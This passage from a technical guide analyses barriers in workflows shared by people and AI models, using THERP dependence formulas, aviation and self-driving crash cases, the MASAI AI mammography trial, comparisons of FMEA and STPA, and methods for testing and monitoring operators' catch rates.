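| Zero | *N* | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With high dependence, a second check that looks 90% reliable does not even halve the number of errors that get through.

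To choose a level, the fuel storage report has analysts ask what would let the checker notice an error that the first person did not. The answer can differ for each error, even when the task is as simple as opening a valve:

- If the first worker forgets the valve, nobody may call the checker, because the check starts when the worker reports that the job is done.
- If the worker opens the wrong valve and then shows the checker which one to look at, the checker confirms that the wrong valve is open.
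- If the valve is only partly open, the checker may see nothing that the worker did not see.

There is also a danger in the other direction, because a worker who knows that a checker will follow may take less care.

The formulas look more exact than they are. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*, where the weight *a* is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. The handbook gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

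Yang and Park estimated the weight from the errors of student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator, because professionals rarely made mistakes on it. The weights for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. These are early results from 12 to 16 trials per pair, and one of the two weights of 100% comes from a single student who got both actions wrong. Every pair in the published examples had at least one trial in which both actions failed, which pushes the estimates up.

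The same expression can be fitted to the counts of missed cancers. In Seoul, the radiologists missed 46.5% of all the cancers and 79% of those that the model missed, so

*a* = (0.79 − 0.465) / (1 − 0.465) = 0.61.

The Dutch figures give 0.52. Both are above THERP's high level, although the radiologists and the models never saw each other's answers. Cancers that did not show on the images may account for much of this. Still, an analyst with no data on a particular reader and model would do better to start from "high" than from "low", and to lower the level only when a count justifies it.

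In a newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, analysts examine how failing at one action changes the conditions for the next, rather than how closely the two actions are linked in general. For instance, a nurse who has misread a pump's display makes the next decision with a wrong idea of the dose and less time to correct it. These changes are harder to turn into a single number, but they give the analyst something to fix.

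### Filling in the table

The analyst can now complete the barrier table in five steps:

1. List every unsafe failure mode of the model and the operator, and add separate lines for joint failures and for errors that one leads the other to make.
2. For each failure of the model, look for a person who would catch it, and write down what that person would see that the model did not.
3. For each failure of the operator, look for a model output that would reveal it, and write down who or what would act on that output.
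4. For each joint failure, find a third barrier that depends on neither of them.
5. Beside each barrier, record how it detects, decides and acts, what it shares with the failure, and the evidence that it works.

For the pump, four of the lines might look like this:

| Failure mode | Barrier | It counts only if |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises the dose although the patient's blood pressure is normal | The nurse compares the dose with the pressure and stops the pump | The nurse checks often enough to act before the patient comes to harm |
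| The nurse enters the wrong body weight | The model compares the weight with the patient's record, and the pump refuses to start | The weight in the record comes from a separate measurement |
| A faulty sensor shows low pressure, so the model raises the dose and the nurse agrees | A maximum rate built into the pump | Nobody can raise the maximum at the bedside, and it is safe for this patient |
| The screen wrongly shows "stable", so the nurse skips a check | A separate monitor alerts a different nurse | The monitor has its own sensor, and the other nurse is free to come |

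The third line shows why joint failures need their own entry. In the first line, the nurse is a reasonable barrier against the model's errors. But when the sensor is at fault, the nurse and the model are both working from the same wrong number, so the nurse's agreement provides no extra protection.

An analyst must strike out a listed barrier if any of these is true:

- It detects the problem, but nobody has the job or the means to act.
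- It relies on the person, sensor, data or software whose failure it is supposed to catch.
- The response takes longer than the time available.
- It is only a procedure, a training course or an instruction to be careful.
- It is an informal habit that no procedure requires and no record shows.
- Nobody has evidence that it works for this particular failure.

The last rule is strict, and the fuel storage report is just as strict about checks by a second person. If there is any doubt about such a check, the company may not claim credit for it. Staff need not stop doing something because its entry was struck out. An informal glance at the pump may well save someone, but the hospital can't count on it. If a line has no barriers left, the hospital has to add one, change the design or stop using the pump in that way.

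### When one barrier is enough

Suppose the pump's model makes a certain error once a month and the nurse catches nine out of ten. About 1.2 errors a year still reach a patient. The hospital may reasonably accept that if each error leads to an unnecessary blood test, but not if each one causes a death. Better training for the nurse will not reduce 1.2 deaths a year to an acceptable level.

The number of barriers therefore depends on how far the failure's frequency is from the target for that harm. A person responding to an ordinary alarm can reduce that frequency by a factor of ten at most. An alarm that meets the stricter standard can be credited with a larger reduction, but the fuel storage report rules out the standard's higher grades for any barrier that includes an operator's response. For a grave harm, the analyst will therefore usually need at least one barrier that does not depend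 on anyone's attention. Uncertainty is another reason to have more than one barrier, because if the hospital has overestimated its only barrier, nothing else protects the patient. Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe rests on similar reasoning.

Adding barriers everywhere would also be a mistake. Each one takes time, and most raise false alarms that make people less responsive to real ones. A second signature on every blood test could leave a nurse with less time to watch the pump. For a minor harm, one tested barrier is often the better choice.

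### Two barriers that existed on paper

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had an automatic trim function, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set it off repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had relied on the pilots as the barrier, assuming they would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it.

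The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It concluded that the pilots had not responded as the assessment assumed, and that FAA guidance had let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. In AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describes crews who faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". He also stressed that the report did not analyse what the pilots did, so its finding is about the assessment.

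Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the trim movement and left out the other warnings a faulty sensor would trigger. The barrier failed the test of independence because the false reading that set off MCAS also set off cockpit alarms that made the problem harder to recognise. A barrier table with the entry "pilot counters the trim" would have needed evidence from pilots dealing with all those alarms.

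The board recommended improving design, procedures or training wherever pilots may not act as a manufacturer assumes, and finding better ways to validate such assumptions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Its recommendations cover the MAX and most other passenger aircraft.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The listed barrier was a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the driver had been looking at a mobile phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

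The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber had built in a pause to avoid reacting to false alarms. The driver got no warning until that pause ended, so the barrier depended on a person noticing the danger unaided, after hours of watching a car that mostly drove itself.

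The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber could have reviewed video of its drivers at work but rarely did, so it seldom checked whether this barrier was working. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking could have served as a third barrier when the software and the driver both failed, but Uber had switched it off whenever its own system was driving.

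## A worked analysis of AI-supported breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) suits a complete analysis because its papers describe the workflow in detail and the researchers followed the women for two years. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

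### The workflow

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure for the AI group in their safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the same procedure for the whole trial:

1. A radiographer takes two X-rays of each breast.
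2. The AI scores the examination from 1 to 10. If it can't produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.
3. Examinations that score 1 to 9 go on a list for one radiologist, and those that score 10 go on a list for two. The software flags the riskiest 1%.
4. The radiologist, who can see the score from the start, reads the images without marks. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then switches on the AI's marks.
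5. If the score is 10, a second radiologist reads the images too and can see the first one's assessment.
6. A reader can ask for new images if the quality is poor, or send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.
7. The radiologists recall the woman or give her a normal result. Their instructions are to recall everyone in the riskiest 1% except for obvious false alarms.

The safety analysis shows where the examinations and the cancers ended up:

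| AI score | Who read the images | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist, no marks | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One radiologist, with marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with marks | 2,875 | 208 |
| None | Two radiologists, no marks | 306 | 0 |

One radiologist therefore handled 92% of the examinations, and these contained 15% of the cancers found.

The second step contains a well-designed barrier. When the AI fails to produce a score, the examination goes back to two readers, so the failure adds time without reducing safety. This happened to 368 of the 53,043 women in the AI group.

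The fourth step is more debatable. The researchers let radiologists see the AI's score because they expected a low score to make them less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to pass a cancer as normal. That may well improve the average result, but a radiologist who knows that the AI gave a low score is not an independent check on that score.

### The barrier table

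In the table, "late" marks a failure that only symptoms or the next screening can reveal. The next screening is usually 18 months to two years away. Cancers that cause symptoms before then are often aggressive, so a late barrier limits the harm at best.

| Failure | Effect | Barrier | What the barrier shares with the failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives a visible cancer a score of 1–7 | The case loses its second reader and gets no marks | The single reader | The image, and the low score, which the reader can see | Weak |
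| A reader accepts a poor image | The cancer may not show | A second reader, if the score is 10 | The image, and the first reader's opinion of it | Late for scores 1–9, weak for 10 |
| The AI marks the wrong area | The reader may study the mark and overlook the cancer | The reader's first look, without marks | The image and the score | Adequate |
| An update shifts the scores | Some cancers move to the list for one reader | None in the workflow; the unit could test the update on stored images | Nothing, if the unit already knows which women had cancer | Missing |
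| The reader misses a cancer without a mark | The woman gets a normal result | A second reader, if the score is 10 | The image, the missing mark and the first reader's opinion | Late for scores 1–9, weak for 10 |
| The reader dismisses a correct mark | The woman gets a normal result although the AI found her cancer | A second reader, if the score is 10, and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% | The first reader's opinion; the first reader also applies the instruction | Late for scores 8–9, weak for 10 |
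| The reader follows a false mark | A healthy woman has further tests | A consensus meeting, if the reader asks for one, then the tests | The meeting uses the same images; a biopsy does not | Adequate against needless treatment, weak against needless tests |
| The second reader follows the first | Two readings amount to one opinion | A consensus meeting, if either reader asks for one | The two readers, who see no reason to ask | Late |
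| Nobody sends the recall letter | A woman with a suspicious mammogram waits for news | None in the workflow | – | Late |
| The cancer does not show on the image | The AI and every reader miss it | None in the workflow | – | Late |

A single reader has nobody to correct a miss. The consensus meeting doesn't correct such misses, because a case reaches it only if the reader already has doubts.

### The evidence behind the verdicts

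Wrong marks seem less dangerous than they sound. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, studied the same version of the AI on Norwegian mammograms. Their sample included 126 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and the AI had scored 10. The AI had marked all of these correctly in at least one of the two views.

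They then took 120 interval cancers with a score of 10, whose mammograms two radiologists had cleared without seeing the AI's output. The AI had marked the wrong place in 27 of them. When four radiologists reviewed the images, knowing where the cancer was, they saw a significant sign of it in only one of the 27. A wrong mark would therefore seldom have distracted a reader from a cancer they could otherwise have found.

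The AI had marked the right place in the other 93, but those marks would not necessarily have led to a recall. The reviewers judged 37 of these mammograms normal, found only vague changes in 31, and found clearer signs in 25. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark may therefore be making a reasonable decision based on what is on the screen.

In MASAI, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists are needed to keep false alarms down. But some of the roughly 400 women who were not recalled may have had cancer. One possible barrier is to send each of these cases to a consensus meeting before anyone closes it. That would add at most 400 meetings to the 2,023 held in the AI group. The Stockholm trial already held such a discussion for every case its model flagged.

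The AI can also fail to mark a cancer. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, a study of the same product elsewhere in Sweden, found that the AI did not outline 17% of 120 cancers detected by radiologists.

**Updates.** In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the trial's version of the AI and a newer one on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. These included 737 cancers found at screening and 200 interval cancers.

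| | Rose to a score of 10 | Fell below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers | 23 | 24 |

The newer version is better overall, but under MASAI's rules the update would have left 35 of these cancers with one reader instead of two. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although nearly a quarter of the cancers moved into or out of that score.

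Scores can also shift without an update. The makers calibrated the AI to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than planned had two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI went live at 12 NHS sites, its scores differed enough from those in earlier tests that the cut-off needed resetting.

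Readers asked for new images for 44 women in the AI group and 52 in the control group, or about one woman in 1,100 overall. These counts don't measure how often readers should have rejected an image. A check of image quality by someone who isn't reading the case would be a more independent barrier.

The missing recall letter is probably the easiest gap to close. Software could compare each day's recall decisions with the appointments booked and alert a clerk to any difference. This check takes none of the radiologists' time and is independent of the reading.

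**Cancers not visible on the mammogram.** *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 of 119 Swiss interval cancers (69%) showed no abnormality on the screening mammogram, even in hindsight. Another kind of scan might have found some of them. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* cites a Dutch trial in which inviting women for MRI halved the number of interval cancers.

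Offering everybody an MRI scan would be expensive, so a Swedish trial used AI to select candidates. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women with negative mammograms whom the AI rated as high risk. Among those who had an MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Selective MRI is the most promising barrier for the last line of the table, but, like the failure, it depends on the AI. A woman gets the scan only if the AI rates her risk as high, so a cancer in a woman with a low rating still has no early barrier.

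### Low-scored cancers in numbers

The first line of the table leads to harm if the AI gives a cancer a low score and the only reader then misses it. The following values are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 women with cancer attend screening, the AI scores 100 of the cancers between 1 and 7, and a reader misses 20% of cancers on average. THERP's formulas for dependence give these losses:

| Dependence | Reader's miss rate for low-scored cancers | Cancers lost out of 100 |
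|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6 × 0.2)/7 = 31% | 31 |
| High | (1 + 0.2)/2 = 60% | 60 |

The Norwegian data give some idea of which line is realistic. The trial's version of the AI scored 93 of the 937 cancers between 1 and 7, which is close to the assumed 100 in 1,000. Two radiologists, who had not seen the scores, missed 200 of the 937 cancers (21%), but 61 of the 93 with low scores (66%). That 66% miss rate is slightly worse than the one in the high-dependence line.

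Invisible cancers again account for part of this. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers found no sign of cancer in 12 of 19 interval cancers that the AI had scored 1 to 7. If the same proportion held in Norway, about 22 of the 61 missed cancers would have shown some sign. The radiologists would then have missed 22 of the 54 low-scored cancers that a reader could have seen, or 41%. This rough figure falls between moderate and high dependence, but it comes from two readers who did not know the AI's score. High dependence is the safer assumption for a single reader who does know it.

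However, a cancer with a low score isn't always faint. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, tested an older version of the AI on 68 cancers that radiologists had found. It gave seven of them a score of 5 or less, and reviewers considered six of those clearly visible. The reviewers in Norway judged only 5 of 24 low-scored cancers to be clear misses by the AI. Both samples leave out cancers that radiologists had missed, so the results overstate how well a single reader works as a barrier.

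A second radiologist would also have missed some of the lost cancers, so not all of them are lost because of the AI. If the second radiologist had the same miss rate as the first and missed cancers independently, they would catch 16 of the 20 lost cancers at zero dependence and 24 of the 60 at high dependence. Moving from two readers to one would therefore lose at most 24 of the 1,000 cancers, even on the pessimistic assumption. Catching the remaining 36 of the 60 would require a barrier other than a second look at the same image.

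This path leaves out cancers with a score of 8 or 9, which also have only one reader. With those included, 22% of the Norwegian cancers would have had one reader instead of two under MASAI's rules, although the AI's marks would have been available for some of them.

MASAI provides weak evidence that single readers do miss more cancers. Single readers in the Swedish trial found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, whereas pairs of radiologists in Norway found 0.4. But the Swedish figure is based on six cancers, and the Norwegian women were older on average, so chance or age may explain the difference.

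### Comparing the table with the trial's results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened over the following two years. The table combines its results with the earlier counts. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two workflows were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this value is below 0.05.

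| | AI group | Control group | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Ratio 1.29 (95% range 1.09–1.51), *p* = 0.002 |
| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 | Ratio 0.88 (95% range 0.65–1.18), *p* = 0.41 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | *p* = 0.031 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | *p* = 0.92 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer |

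The trial mainly tested whether the AI workflow led to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the workflow passed. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the data don't rule out an increase. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' statement that the trial was not powered to show superiority. England's trial with nearly 700,000 women may narrow the range, but it will take three years, according to *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026).

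The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is based only on known cancers, of which the AI group had 420 and the control group 355. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects cancers in the control group that nobody had diagnosed after two years. If the control group also had about 420 cancers, double reading found only 62% of them. Some of the undiagnosed cancers will turn up at the next screening, and others might never cause any harm. The AI workflow clearly found more cancers, but these figures don't show how many women benefited.

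The results test some parts of the barrier table better than others. They test most directly whether readers follow false marks. If readers had done so often, the AI group would have had many more false positives, but it had only seven more. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues conclude from the unchanged false-positive rate in their safety analysis that harmful automation bias did not seem to occur. That goes too far, because the false-positive rate cannot show whether readers trusted low scores and missed cancers. Fewer false positives among women with low scores could also have hidden extra ones among women with high scores.

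The results test four other failures only as a group: the AI giving visible cancers low scores, the AI marking the wrong place, readers missing unmarked cancers, and readers dismissing correct marks. If these had caused many more misses than the AI prevented, interval cancers would have risen, but the net result can't show how often each failure occurred. If a tenth of the 420 cancers in the AI group, or 42, had scores of 1 to 7, a single reader would miss about 8 of them at zero dependence and 25 at high dependence. The difference of 17 is much smaller than the trial's uncertainty about the number of interval cancers, which ranges from roughly 60 to 110 in a group of this size. MASAI therefore can't show which dependence level is right.

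Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 compared with 40. The lower lobular count could be chance. Low AI scores don't obviously explain it, because the older version of the AI gave 10 of 11 lobular cancers a score of 6 or more. A unit should still give lobular cancer its own line in the table until the shortfall is explained.

The trial leaves the remaining failures largely untested:

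- **Updates:** the researchers used one version of the AI throughout.
- **Poor images and unsent letters:** these can happen in either group, so a comparison between the groups says little about how common they are.
- **The second reader following the first:** second readers in the control group could also see the first reader's assessment.
- **Invisible cancers:** neither group had a routine extra scan to look for them.

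All the results come from a single round of screening, one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. These results can't show whether radiologists come to rely too much on the scores over the years, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues regard as a possible risk.

The researchers are now collecting some of the missing evidence. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that they are running the same AI on the control group's images and checking which interval cancers were visible in hindsight. Comparing women with the same score in both groups would show how many low-scored cancers a second reader finds that a single reader who knows the score misses.

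## Testing the analysis and keeping it current

The barrier table for breast screening has ten lines, and another team might have written different ones. Researchers have tested how much this matters, mostly in hospitals, by giving two teams the same process to analyse or by comparing a team's predictions with incident reports.

### Two teams, one process

In 2009 two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust each ran an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. They mapped the process in much the same way. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each missed about two-thirds of what the other found. Their ratings also differed so much that they would have tackled different problems first.

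Teams that identify the same failure can still score its risk differently. For *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two teams of pharmacists analyse how one Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines. One team gave a risk score of 36 out of 100 to a pharmacist copying the wrong dose onto a label, and the other gave it 6. The paper gives contradictory counts of the failures both teams found, so we can't tell from it whether their lists overlapped more than those of the English teams.

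A single agreed score can also hide disagreement within a team. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), team members at an English cancer centre separately rated 34 failures in lung radiotherapy. For half of the failures, their ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The team then agreed on common scores in a two-hour meeting.

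*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for people taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members used HFMEA. Five others with similar jobs used SWIFT, a structured brainstorm in which a facilitator asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The HFMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. The SWIFT group fully identified none of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group considered most serious, and partly identified five of them.

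The overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. If partial matches count as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If the groups worked independently, the HFMEA group should also have found about 37% of all the risks. Potts and colleagues therefore estimated a total of 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither.

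This calculation assumes that the two groups miss risks independently, just as multiplying the miss rates of a reader and a model assumes that their misses are independent. If some risks are hard for everybody to think of, the true total is higher. Both groups also had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the task, which ended where the service's responsibility ended. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors as a key problem, but it hardly appeared on either list. The HFMEA group did raise the question of whether patients understood their treatment, then set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. A diagram of AI-supported screening that runs from the X-ray to the recall letter could leave out the software supplier in the same way.

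These comparisons can't show which team was right, because nobody has a complete list of the risks. Potts and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the session length, since each group used only one method and the HFMEA session was three times as long. Because teams find different risks, a hospital will probably cover more by having two small teams work separately and merge their lists than by using one large team. If the two lists overlap little, many risks are probably still missing.

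### Predictions and incident reports

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two English antibiotic teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had predicted. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

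Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar proportion. Over two years, staff reported 38 incidents in lung radiotherapy, and the FMEA had not predicted 13 of them. Most of the 13 were delays or problems with appointments, and in two cases staff had not taken a scan that was due. The team had mainly discussed what people might do wrong and had paid less attention to what they might not do at all. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest asking what makes sure that each step happens. They also cite an American analysis that failed to predict 13 of 33 incidents.

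In these three comparisons, the analysts had missed between a third and two-fifths of the incidents that staff reported. It is less clear how serious the missed failures were. In lung radiotherapy they were mostly minor, but a German radiotherapy department that used incident reports to extend its FMEA (described below) rated the additional failures about as risky as the original ones.

Incident reports are an imperfect test, for several reasons:

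- Staff report only what they notice. A cancer that the reader and the model both miss produces no report on the day.
- Some groups report more than others. Physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 radiotherapy reports, and doctors submitted none.
- A good barrier prevents incidents, so a correctly predicted failure may never appear in the records.
- A broadly worded failure mode, such as "planner produces an undeliverable plan", will match many incidents without helping anyone prevent them.

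The antibiotic teams expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Either the teams were too pessimistic or staff did not report most incidents, and the records are not enough to tell which.

The same reports can also show whether barriers work. In two of the 38 radiotherapy incidents, the radiographer who checked the treatment plan missed errors in the instructions for keeping the patient still. Staff found both errors from images taken at the first treatment. A barrier table should record that the check failed and that the later imaging worked.

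### FMEA and STPA on the same system

A team that uses STPA may still need an FMEA, because each method can find hazards that the other misses. For a car's collision-avoidance system, FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, but only 13 were the same. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with mammograms, describes STPA as often considered a superset of the older methods, which is a stronger claim than the comparisons support.

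In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students into three groups and had them apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students identified more safety requirements with STPA, but it took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to use. Results from 21 students are weak evidence of what experienced engineers would find.

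In hospitals the two methods produce lists that are hard to compare. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) includes a study that used both methods on the same form of radiosurgery. The FMEA listed 132 failure modes, and the STPA listed 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios that could cause them. The counts are a poor guide to which analysis was better, since one failure mode may cover several scenarios. The level of detail varies even within a single method, with published FMEAs of radiosurgery listing from 86 to 409 failure modes.

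A long list also takes work to use. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) analysed a highly automated system that adjusts a patient's radiotherapy plan at each session. They identified 496 unsafe control actions, most arising from how people and software worked together. Existing checks would catch 257, leaving 239. They added team meetings, training and reviews by a second physicist, but treatments began during the study, so they could not measure whether errors became less common.

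None of these comparisons shows that either method prevents accidents. To test that, researchers would have to follow many hospitals that used different methods, or none, and count the patients harmed. For a team made up of a person and an AI model, which method they choose probably matters less than whether they test the resulting barriers.

### Testing a barrier with known errors

A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the model processes real cases but nobody sees its output. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for one in Singapore. For six months a model would estimate each emergency patient's risk of dying, while nurses decided as usual how urgently to treat the patient. Such a trial shows how the model performs on local patients and where it disagrees with the staff. Outcomes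 become harder to interpret once nurses act on the scores, because a patient with a high score may survive only because the score led to faster treatment.

A silent trial can't show how people respond to the model's mistakes. To find that out, the hospital has to show them some:

1. Choose one line of the barrier table, and write down the catch rate it relies on.
2. Collect errors of that kind that the model has really made, for example in the silent trial.
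3. Mix them with correct outputs in simulated work, with the usual time pressure and interruptions, and don't tell the operators which are wrong.
4. Record separately whether each operator noticed the error, made the right decision and acted in time.
5. Count how often operators rejected correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

The number of errors needed depends on the claim, and the 3/*n* rule for model failures also applies to operators' misses. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The upper limit on the miss rate is about 4.7/*n* with one miss and about 6.3/*n* with two.

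| Claimed catch rate | Errors needed if operators miss none | If they miss one | If they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| At least 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| At least 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

A hospital testing whether nurses catch errors should allow for some misses. A nurse who catches 95% of errors has only about a one-in-five chance of catching 30 in a row (0.95<sup>30</sup> = 0.21), so a test that allowed no misses would usually reject a barrier that was good enough.

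Disproving a bad claim takes far fewer trials. Suppose a hospital assumes a miss rate of 10%, and three of the first four physicians it tests miss the error, the same proportion as in the MedStar simulations. If the assumption were correct, a result that bad would happen in about one of every 270 tests of four physicians. A clinic too small to run 300 trials could still run a test of this size.

The trials also have to be independent. Showing 30 errors to each of ten nurses gives 300 answers, but a single nurse who never looks at the screen adds 30 misses. Because answers from the same nurse tend to be alike, the 300 answers provide less information than 300 independent trials would, and the table's figures are too optimistic. It is better to test many nurses with a few errors each and to include nurses from the night shift.

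### Why operators catch fewer errors when errors are rare

A test in which errors are common makes a barrier look more reliable than it is when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

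People who rarely find a problem tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. This is usually sensible because most suspicious signs, such as faint shadows on a screening mammogram, are harmless. An operator who has just found three errors in a test expects a fourth, but during normal work the same operator may have seen a thousand correct outputs since the last error, each giving them slightly more reason to trust the next.

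The most realistic test therefore mixes a few errors with many correct outputs, so it requires a lot of checking. If one output in 100 is wrong, an operator has to check 3,000 outputs to see 30 errors. Spreading the test over months of ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, makes this possible, provided someone removes each planted error before it can affect a patient. A hospital that can only run a short test should treat the result as the best its staff are likely to do. Evans and colleagues found that the miss rate in practice was two and a half times the rate in the test session, so a barrier that barely passes a short test probably isn't good enough.

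### What to watch after deployment

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of an AI system's reliability goes out of date when the model, its data or its tools change, and that even a new prompt calls for retesting whatever it affects. Some of these changes happen without any decision by the hospital, so someone has to watch for them.

| What to watch | Example of a warning | Why it can mislead |
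|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and software | The supplier installs an update | Average accuracy may rise while some cases get worse |
| Inputs | A new scanner, or an unusual number of high scores | Many changes are harmless |
| Override rate | Readers dismiss far fewer marks than last year | The model may have improved, or readers may have stopped checking |
| Disagreements | The model flags many cases that readers pass as normal | Joint misses cause no disagreement |
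| Misses discovered later | More interval cancers than expected | They take years to appear, and small numbers vary by chance |

The override rate is easy to collect but easily misread. If it falls from 10% to 2%, the hospital can repeat the test with known errors to find out why. If operators catch as many errors as before, the model has probably improved, but if they catch fewer, they have come to rely on it too much.

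Joint misses need a different approach because the person and the model agree. Where errors are common, an independent expert can recheck a random sample of agreed cases. In the University of California pilot, about one in 20 AI-drafted clinical notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm. At that rate, rechecking 100 physician-signed notes should show whether physicians miss many of these errors.

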